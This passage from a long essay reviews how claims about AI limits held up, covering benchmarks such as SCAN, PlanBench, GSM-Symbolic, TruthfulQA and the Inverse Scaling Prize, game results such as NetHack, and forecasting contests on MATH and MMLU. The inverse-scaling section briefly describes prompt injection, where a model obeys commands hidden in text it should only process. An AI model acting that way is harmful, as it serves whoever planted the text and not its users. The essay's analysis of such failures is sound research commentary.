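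Zellers and colleagues wanted benchmarks to keep evolving in this way, and would call a task solved only when nobody can build a new version that current models fail. This is a reasonable goal for research, but it strongly favours sceptics when used to judge claims about limits, because another round of filtering may produce a low score after any high one.

### Old failures cited as current ones

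Bowman's main concern is what he calls underclaiming, when researchers' statements make current systems look much less capable than they are. In one of his examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool reading-comprehension models. The best model in their study scored 81 on ordinary passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the altered passages. Yet a 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

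Bowman also sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, all about the weaknesses of pretrained language models. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which dates from 2018. The median lag between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. In a later check of another conference, it was two years.

A lag of that length can reverse a conclusion. Winograd schemas test common sense through pronouns, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the reader must work out what "it" refers to. On one set of these schemas, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar design, scored 96%. A researcher could have run most BERT analyses on DeBERTa with hardly any changes.

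Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that older models make it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But in 2026 the much larger audit by Gringras and Salahshoor found that researchers were still testing models well behind the best available and writing about "AI" in general.

Bowman thinks the opposite error is just as real. He cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed human parity in machine translation and, in his view, severely overstated what the system could do. He also thinks researchers have good reason to distrust high scores, because disappointment has so often followed them. For example, a reader who took BERT's 86% on SWAG as near-human common sense would have been badly wrong. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

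### SCAN and the new verb

A person who learns an invented verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, concluded that this ability was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks". Their benchmark, SCAN, has 20,910 commands such as "jump left twice", which a network must translate into a sequence of actions. They tried 180 designs of small recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, and trained them from scratch on part of the data.

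When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. In another experiment, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but included verbs such as "walk" and "run" in all their combinations. The best network then got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

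The contrast between 99.8% and 1.2% is much more informative than a low score alone, because the task and the type of network stayed the same and only the relation between the training and test data changed. Two other results help narrow down the cause. With "turn left" as the new command, the best score was 90.3%, probably because the left-turn action also appeared in the answers to many other commands. After 32 examples of "jump" in combination, the score on the remaining combinations rose to 88.4%, so the networks could generalise, but they needed far more examples than a person would.

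The conclusion was broader than the experiments. Lake and Baroni tested only recurrent networks, although the transformer had appeared a few months earlier. They left convolutional networks, which had recently matched or beaten recurrent ones at translation, for future work. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up in which convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their errors showed that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a critique by Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, found that SCAN does not always capture the kind of generalisation it was meant to test.

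Lake and Baroni had suggested several remedies, including training a network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn. In 2023 they reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* that a standard transformer trained this way handled new verbs almost perfectly but still failed on longer sequences. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had already got a model to handle longer sequences in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 a prompt with 14 examples of how to break a command into simpler ones, and it scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompts it scored 16%.

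That second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because code-davinci-002 had been trained on many sentences containing "jump", while the original question was about a word that is new to the network. Still, the 2017 conclusion was correct for the networks that Lake and Baroni had trained, though it did not hold for neural networks in general, and one of the remedies they proposed worked on the new verbs.

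### PlanBench and a claim with a date on it

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) are more careful in *PlanBench*. They make no prediction, writing only that language models are ineffective at reasoning about actions and change "as of right now". The paper's original title, *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, sounded more general. In the main task, a model has to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and a program checks whether the plan works. GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 problems and the older InstructGPT 6.8%.

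PlanBench also has disguised versions, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the objects and actions. The logic is unchanged, so a conventional planning program would do as well on these as on the ordinary versions. In 2024, a team that included Valmeekam tested OpenAI's o1-preview for *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of a version disguised with misleading words. The ordinary version was no longer difficult, but the gap is good evidence that familiar wording still helped the model a lot.

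### GSM-Symbolic and the five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a test from Apple, is built from GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of school word problems. The researchers turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called NoOp that adds an irrelevant remark to each question. In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

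Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. In an appendix, they explicitly predict, based on the results so far, that more training data will not make language models reason better. The table gives accuracy for three of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
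|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The results with irrelevant remarks are the strongest evidence. Even o1-preview, the best model in the study, scored 15 points lower when they were added, and some of the other models did not reliably improve when shown eight solved versions of the same question. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret because the paper gives no human scores, and some schoolchildren would surely be misled by the remarks too.

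Other parts of the argument are weaker. Mirzadeh and colleagues treat variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. GPT-4o's score varied by about 1.9 points from set to set, but the score of someone who understood the mathematics perfectly and made careless mistakes on 5% of questions would vary by about 2.2 points on sets of 100. They also acknowledge that the drops in score from the original questions to the new versions are not significant under a different statistical test, which critics prefer.

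The prediction about training data rests on a single experiment. The researchers fine-tuned one small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 questions with one extra clause. It got slightly better at those and worse at questions with two extra clauses. Practice on one narrow type of question did not carry over to a harder type, but that does not show that more data will not help. The table gives some evidence against the prediction, since two extra clauses lower Gemma's score by 45 points and o1-preview's by only 2. The paper suggests that better training data and further training after pretraining may explain why the o1 models did so well.

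### The Illusion of Thinking

Several of the same researchers went further the following year in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), suggesting that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each model got 25 attempts at each size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits.

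The Alignment Forum critique, which came out within days, objected to output limits and to impossible puzzles, namely river crossings in which a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules. It also argued that models wrote less because they recognised that listing every Tower of Hanoi move was impractical. The models could also write a short program that solves the puzzle, as most people would if asked for 1,023 moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus doing most of the drafting, similarly complained that the tests could not distinguish "reasoning from typing".

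In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and defended the rest. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well below the 12-disk cutoff. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves to solve, and the models typically made their first mistake around move 40. Giving a model the algorithm didn't help, even though it then only had to carry out the steps. Shojaee and colleagues questioned whether a model that cannot reliably follow a long procedure should be trusted to write complex code or coordinate several tools.

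That is a fair practical concern, because a single wrong step can ruin a long calculation. But small error rates can compound into a sudden collapse without any barrier, since an attempt counts only if every move is legal and the last one completes the tower. A model that gets 99% of its moves right at every size, with independent errors, would finish five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and eight disks 8%. At ten disks it would succeed about once in 29,000 attempts.

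Compounding errors explain failures on the river puzzle less easily. With three pairs it takes only 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four. The solver has to search for a safe sequence of crossings, which is harder than following a known procedure. The Alignment Forum critique reports that models did much better when the puzzle appeared under its traditional names, "missionaries and cannibals" or "jealous husbands". This suggests that they partly remembered the solution, which favours the Apple researchers despite the critique's overall verdict.

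In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested the claim about long procedures. They split a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi into single moves, gave a small OpenAI model the rule for choosing the next move, and took a vote among several answers at each step. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. As with the change of harness on ARC-AGI-3, the improvement came from the software around the model. The result does not show that a model can find the rule or keep its place in one long answer, so the narrow finding about unaided models stands. But after about five months, the earlier Tower of Hanoi results were no longer evidence of a fundamental barrier for AI systems.

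### Why new benchmarks start with failures

Researchers have a good reason to publish tests that models fail, since a benchmark that the best models already pass leaves no room to measure progress. But if researchers try 100 ideas for a test and models fail ten, those ten are likely to become papers and the other 90 are not, so someone reading the literature to learn what AI cannot do will find little sign of the successes. Adversarial filtering strengthens this effect, because its users can keep replacing answers until the models fail.

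Researchers also face some pressure to draw general conclusions, because a fundamental barrier to reasoning attracts more attention than five models making mistakes in the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks. Bowman notes that peer review already does a fair amount to curb exaggerated claims of success, and asks reviewers to be as strict with claims of failure, including those that sound modest. None of this makes a particular claim false, and the contrast in SCAN or the disguised problems in PlanBench would be good evidence whatever the researchers' motives.

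Bowman also points out that failures go out of date faster than successes. Developers deliberately carry successes over from one generation of models to the next and try to eliminate failures. A new benchmark helps them do this by showing where current models fail and giving them a score to improve.

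## Predictions that held, and how complete the record is

Several predictions of limits have held up, though they attract less attention than the ones that failed. Base models still do badly on ARC-AGI-1, and only enlarging the models of 2021 would not have been a practical way to reach 40% on MATH. One of the best-documented correct predictions is in TruthfulQA, which said that scaling alone would not make models much more truthful, explained why, and named methods that would.

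### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A common answer in the human writing that language models learn from is seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. They reasoned that larger models would produce more of them, because larger models predict their training text better.

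GPT-3 behaved as this reasoning suggests. The table shows the percentage of answers that Lin and colleagues rated true, informative, or both. An answer is rated true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" counts as true.

| Who answered | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.35 billion parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
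| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | about 93% | 87% |

Much of the small models' lead came from uninformative answers. If we count only answers that were both true and informative, the largest model scored 4 points higher than the smallest, with 500 times as many parameters. That weakens the paper's headline finding that larger models are less truthful, but the small gain supports the prediction about scaling.

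The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues used that model for adversarial filtering of 437 questions, and wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380, the largest model's average truth score was 28% and the smallest model's was 38%, a gap of 9 points instead of the 12 on the full set. So the filtering explains only a small part of the decline. Scores also fell with size, from 44% to 27%, for GPT-Neo and GPT-J, a separate family not used in the filtering. When Lin and colleagues turned the questions into ordinary trivia by changing a few words, larger models did better, which suggests that the format did not cause the decline.

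TruthfulQA concluded that scaling alone was a less promising way to make models truthful than training them on goals other than imitating web text. It suggested human feedback, better prompts and looking up information, and AI developers soon tried all three. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences and gave WebGPT a search engine. Anthropic trained a model to behave as though it always had a prompt asking for honest, helpful answers. All three models did better than GPT-3, and WebGPT did best, though it was still far below the human score. Versions of Anthropic's model without that extra training provide a control, because their scores fell with size, as GPT-3's had.

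The decline did not last, however. Google's Gopher, whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily for quality, began to improve again at the largest sizes. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also mentions TruthfulQA as a task on which scores fell and then rose as models grew. But the prediction compared methods, and on the evidence up to 2022 it was right. Lin and colleagues also calculated that InstructGPT would need 10^20 parameters to reach even 48% on a multiple-choice version of the test. Unlike the MATH forecast, theirs came with a warning that three data points per model were too few, and a statement that they expected faster progress than the line implied.

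### Tasks on which larger models did worse

A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, sought more tasks on which larger models do worse. It received 99 submissions and gave 11 of them its lowest prize. The organisers gave no higher prizes, partly because many tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in practice. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winners. In one, Memo Trap, the model must write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models were more likely to end it with "fonder".

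Wei and colleagues repeated the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. They call a result U-shaped if scores fall as models get larger and then rise again. The last column of the table adds results from GPT-4 and from three reasoning models that Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*.

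| Task | PaLM's scores as size grows | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction: copy a sentence, mistakes included | U-shaped, largest model below smallest | Longer reasoning helped all three |
| Memo Trap: give a famous phrase a new ending | U-shaped, largest below smallest | GPT-4 below chance; reasoning hurt Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falling | Longer reasoning helped or made little difference |
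| Prompt Injection: copy a command without obeying it | Falling | No result |
| Modus Tollens: accept a valid inference | U-shaped, largest below smallest | GPT-4 near perfect; all three above 98% |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | Falling | GPT-4 mixed |
| NeQA: answer a question containing "not" | U-shaped, largest below smallest | Longer reasoning made little difference |
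| Sig Figs: round to significant figures | U-shaped | No result |
| Into the Unknown: choose the more useful fact | Falling | GPT-4 good |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds | U-shaped | GPT-4 at 100% |
| Repetitive Algebra: ignore a misleading run of answers | Rising | GPT-4 near perfect |

On the most generous count, the downward trend in scores had reversed on seven of the 11 tasks by PaLM. On four of those seven, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest, which leaves three clear reversals. Scores on the other four tasks kept falling as the models grew, but the curves became U-shaped or flat when Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt. GPT-4 then did well on four tasks and badly on Memo Trap, but OpenAI had changed more than the size of the model, so its scores are weak evidence about the effect of scale alone.

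The test's design partly caused some of these swings. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that leans towards "Yes" scores about 100% and one that leans towards "No" scores about 0%, regardless of how well either reasons logically.

The usual explanation for a U-shape is that the real task contains an easier one. In NeQA, a model has to complete "A beagle is not a type of ...". A small model answers more or less at random. A medium-sized one uses the fact that beagles are dogs but ignores the "not", so it confidently gives the wrong answer. A larger one takes the "not" into account. McKenzie and colleagues thought that performance on tasks of this kind would tend to recover with scale, and were less sure about tasks like Memo Trap, where a memorised phrase conflicts with an instruction. The results fit this prediction quite well, but McKenzie and colleagues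 had already seen the PaLM and GPT-4 scores when they wrote it. They expected prompt injection, in which a model obeys commands hidden in text it should only process, to keep getting worse with scale because, in their view, training does not teach models to distinguish instructions from other text.

Gema and colleagues found new failures of a similar kind by varying the length of a model's reasoning instead of its size. One question mentions a board game and a video game, adds some irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many games there are. Claude Opus 4 answered 2 without reasoning first. After long reasoning, it multiplied a stray 13 by 2 and answered 26. On questions like this, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer.

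The score of DeepSeek's R1 fell much further, from 70% to 30%, but only when Gema and colleagues let its reasoning length vary and compared its shorter and longer attempts. A model may write more when it is struggling with a problem, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. The Opus 4 result is better evidence because it also appeared when the testers set the reasoning budget.

Larger models sometimes do worse on ordinary benchmarks too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones, by an average of 28 points. That average is probably inflated, because selecting problems that small models won also selects for luck. The contest's general conclusion that scale alone may not bring progress on some tasks has held up, but performance on any particular task usually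 did not keep getting worse with larger models.

### Long games, and limits that hold by proof

At the start of 2026, long computer games looked like good candidates for a lasting limit on AI. In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters, and a single death ends the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 4.64% progress when it could call ready-made routines and 1.78% when it had to choose every basic action itself. Choosing every action also cost about eight times as much per game.

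OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes this as the first recorded win by a language model, as far as he could determine. In January, he had been convinced that a model would need a meticulously handcrafted harness to win, but Astra wrote its own. It won on its third attempt after 37,140 game turns, and was allowed to consult outside information, including the game's source code.

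Astra won one of its three attempts, but three attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed, and *PRO-LONG* (2026) warns that NetHack results vary a lot between runs. According to that paper, the standard agent on the BALROG leaderboard, a common source of NetHack scores, shows a model only its last 16 observations and gives it no tools. Low scores there may partly reflect a short memory, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

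Other long games are at different stages:

- **Minecraft:** In October 2026, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, reported that four agents had beaten the game's final boss in just over 27 hours. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times, on the Easy setting. Unlike in NetHack, they could carry on after dying.
- **Slay the Spire:** The best models win this card game more than 90% of the time on its easiest setting and up to 20% on its hardest, according to Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* A few months earlier they could barely win at all.
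- **Craftax:** Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, trained a network of 14 million parameters from scratch and got 71% of the maximum reward.

These methods have still not solved the hardest setting of Slay the Spire or the last levels of Craftax, but neither failure is a reason to expect a lasting barrier. People also often cite physical tasks for robots and resistance to deliberately altered images as limits. A claim about either needs evidence from the last few months, because a careful observer could have judged NetHack out of reach in January and been wrong by September.

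Proofs give the most durable limits. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that every language model must make some errors. It numbers all possible models and, separately, all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

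The argument applies to any computer program and doesn't depend on evidence about AI. But the "correct" answers are chosen only to make the models fail, and a model could be wrong on its one assigned question and right on every question anybody asks. A second theorem uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. No program can answer that correctly in every case, so a model that always answers yes or no will make infinitely many mistakes. This is a real limit, but it can't be used to predict a model's benchmark score, and a model can avoid the mistakes by answering "I don't know".

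### Forecasts that a benchmark would fall

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also predicted that if scaling continued, HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, "should be solved in a few orders of magnitude". They expected larger models to solve LogiQA, a set of logic puzzles, soon as well.

The outcome forecast for HumanEval came true. Akhtar and colleagues use the benchmark as their example of rapid saturation. Scale explains only part of this, since developers also changed their training methods over the same years, as they did with MATH. The LogiQA forecast is harder to score. It is based on a trend across several sizes of one model, UnifiedQA, and gives no date for human-level performance beyond "relatively soon". LogiQA has also had much less attention than HumanEval, so it is safest to leave that forecast unscored.

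These forecasts show that Hendrycks and colleagues were not generally pessimistic about AI. If anything, they overestimated how much language models could already do, since they wrote that most other text-based tasks were nearly solved, a year before other researchers found enough unsolved ones to make up BIG-Bench Hard. They extended the current trend in each forecast, so their optimism depended on how fast models were improving at the task.

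The rule is riskier when the trend is flat, because a better method can prove wrong a forecast that a benchmark will stay unsolved. A forecast that the benchmark will be solved would just come true sooner. So even unbiased researchers will tend to err more often by being too pessimistic when new methods are being invented quickly.

The same paper shows how a small change to a test can reverse its conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the next item in letter sequences such as "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", and it did terribly. When they replaced the letters with numbers, it got about 40% of the hardest sequences right, roughly twice the average human score.

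### What the famous cases leave out

The famous cases exaggerate how often predictions of AI's limits fail, because failed predictions make better stories. Suppose 30 of 100 such predictions failed, and readers remember half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. They will remember 15 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that about two thirds of such predictions fail.

A prediction made last year has had little time to fail, so counting it as a success would give it too much credit. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, so they record how long each patient has survived so far. Predictions about AI's limits should likewise be recorded with how long each has held so far.

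Many benchmarks also fall out of use before anybody solves them, and then nobody checks the predictions that came with them. Akhtar and colleagues, for example, found 190 benchmarks in developers' reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five reports and had a current leaderboard. BIG-Bench was excluded because it didn't have one. Of the benchmarks they kept, 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old, a difference that could easily be chance. The older group includes only benchmarks that people still use, so its saturation rate doesn't show how many of the forgotten ones today's models would pass.

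Leaked questions can make a prediction look wrong when it was right. If leaks were the main cause of saturation, benchmarks with public questions should saturate faster than those with private ones. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping questions private made little difference, which is some evidence against this, but only 8 of their 60 benchmarks were private.

Wrong answer keys can have the opposite effect, because they keep even a perfect model below 100%. In TruthfulQA, outside checkers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the checkers' mistakes. If 6% of a test's answers are wrong, a model that knows the truth will score about 94%, and a score of 99% suggests that the model has seen the answer key. Some tests have many more errors. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 27% of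 the worked formulas in MathQA, an older set of mathematics questions, did not match the listed answers.

### How to draw a fair sample

A fair count would start with papers chosen without regard to how their predictions fared, such as every benchmark paper at one conference in 2021. Two readers who don't know how the benchmarks fared would copy out every statement about what progress would require, including optimistic ones. Before looking up any scores, they would decide on the threshold for each statement and what words such as "algorithm" mean.

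The next step, finding out whether each prediction held, takes the most work. For abandoned benchmarks, researchers would have to run current models, check the answer keys, and write some new questions of the same kind to check whether the originals had leaked into training data. They would report unresolved predictions separately, with how long each had stood. A hundred predictions would be enough for a rough answer. If 30 had failed, the 95% interval for the true failure rate would run from about 21% to 39%.

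Existing studies have done parts of this. Bowman chose ten conference papers without regard to how their claims turned out. The automated search by Kostikova and colleagues suggests that software could do much of the first reading.

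## Benchmark authors compared with forecasters

Even a fair count of benchmark papers would not show whether their authors are worse than other people at predicting AI. Perhaps anyone would have been wrong about MATH in 2021. The evidence on this is unusually good, because one of the MATH paper's authors paid forecasters to predict AI scores on the benchmark.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on four benchmarks on June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Between 60 and 70 people competed for a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark. Each forecaster assigned probabilities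 to the possible scores, so Steinhardt could check both how close their central estimate was and whether the result fell within the range they had thought plausible.

The forecasters' combined central forecast for MATH was 12.7% in 2022, rising to 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found this surprisingly fast. He was not sure even the top end of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*. Minerva then scored 50.3% in June 2022, when the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely. They had also predicted 57% on MMLU, where the best model got 68%.

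The forecasters were badly wrong about MATH, but Steinhardt, one of its creators, would have done worse. He had the impression that most of his colleagues expected even slower progress than he did, though hardly any had recorded numerical forecasts.

The first miss was so large partly because of luck, since Minerva appeared one day before the deadline. If Google had waited two more days, the best published score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. But the forecast of 52% for 2025 was also much too low, since models passed that score by mid-2023.

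The contest's low pay and restrictive software don't seem to fully explain the forecasters' errors. The average payout was only about $80 per person per benchmark, and Hypermind's software limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

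Forecasters overestimated progress in some areas. On one of the other two benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers cope with deliberately altered pictures, they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. Similarly, according to Planned Obsolescence, machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 overestimated progress in games and robotics but underestimated it in language and programming. They expected AI to write simple Python algorithms such as quicksort in about 2026, but it did so in 2021.

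### The second attempt

Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, and scored them a year later in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The best MATH score as of June 30, 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result of 86.4% was at his 66th percentile. Both forecasts were good, though two is a small sample. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH this time, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

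He listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how much each would add. His guesses included up to 25 points from something better than majority voting, around 5 from more mathematical training data, and 3 to 5 from better prompts. He expected only some of these to happen and arrived at about 14 points in total. The actual gain was 18 or 19 points. He estimated that the largest part, about 8 points, came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions, which he had not really had in mind. He had also forgotten that new models usually get more training data as well as more parameters. His list was incomplete, but it allowed for changes of method, unlike the 10^35 extrapolation, which extended a line through model sizes.

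The crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, did slightly better than Steinhardt that year. Its longest-running question about the benchmark is harder to interpret. Barnett (2021) opened the question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, in December 2021, and it resolved at 94.8%, the score of OpenAI's o1. The closing median on Metaculus was 95.05%, very close to the result, but o1's score had been public for months by then.

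The Metaculus median from August 2023 is more informative. Steinhardt recorded it as 88.9% for 2024, when the best score in his contest was 69.6%. Over the next 17 months, the median rose by about 6 points and the best score by 25, so the crowd had predicted most of the later progress. However, both medians date from after Minerva, so they don't show whether the crowd had predicted the first big jump.

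### The 2022 tournament

In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, began a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts on particular risks and 80 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament had four stages over four months, and it rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

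At the first stage, the superforecasters gave about a 5% chance that any model would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Minerva had reached 50.3% around the time of these forecasts, and Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed that result. They later raised their forecasts, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

They still didn't raise them enough. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

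| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better than superforecasters on all four AI questions, which fits Steinhardt's revised view that experts can forecast benchmarks fairly well when they have to write down numbers. But the questions are not independent tests, since one general mistake about AI would make forecasts on all of them less accurate. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

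The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. This makes it less likely that they were just cautious about new technology in general.

The institute also compared participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or events that rarely happen, which weakens the case for extrapolation. On MATH, a forecast of no change from Minerva's 50.3% would have been about 44 points too low.

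### What a probability makes possible

Forecasters often use the Brier score to judge a predicted probability. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold gives a score of (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Both scores are very poor. One bad score proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Distinguishing bad judgement from bad luck requires scores from a series of questions.

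The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it rises to 0.30, which is worse. A researcher who calls something a fundamental barrier faces no penalty like this for exaggerating.

To score the MATH paper's statement that progress would "likely need new algorithmic advancements", a scorer has to assign a probability to "likely" and decide whether the advance that followed was a new algorithm.

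| Meaning of "likely" | Score if new algorithms were needed | Score if they were not |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

The same sentence can therefore get a nearly perfect score or nearly the worst possible one. It also has no deadline, so there is no date on which to score it.

Hendrycks and colleagues could have written that there was a 10% chance of any model reaching 40% on MATH by the end of 2023. That forecast would have scored 0.81, and readers would have known by the end of June 2022 that something was wrong with the reasoning. But it would have left out the claim about algorithms, which is the part that helps other researchers decide what to work on. Limit predictions usually come with a reason, which would often be lost if forecasts replaced them. The two can be combined, as Steinhardt did when he published a list of possible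 improvements alongside his probabilities.

A prediction with a date but no probability can be graded, but the grade doesn't show whether the forecaster was overconfident. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its yearly predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Getting 33 hits is about right if its writers gave each prediction an even chance, but poor if they were 90% sure of each one.

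### Forecasts for 2025, some of them too fast

By the end of 2024, forecasters had been surprised several times, and a survey by the website AI Digest gives some idea of whether they had adjusted. It had 421 respondents and ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). OpenAI announced o3 during that period, so only some respondents knew its scores. The results below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

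| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
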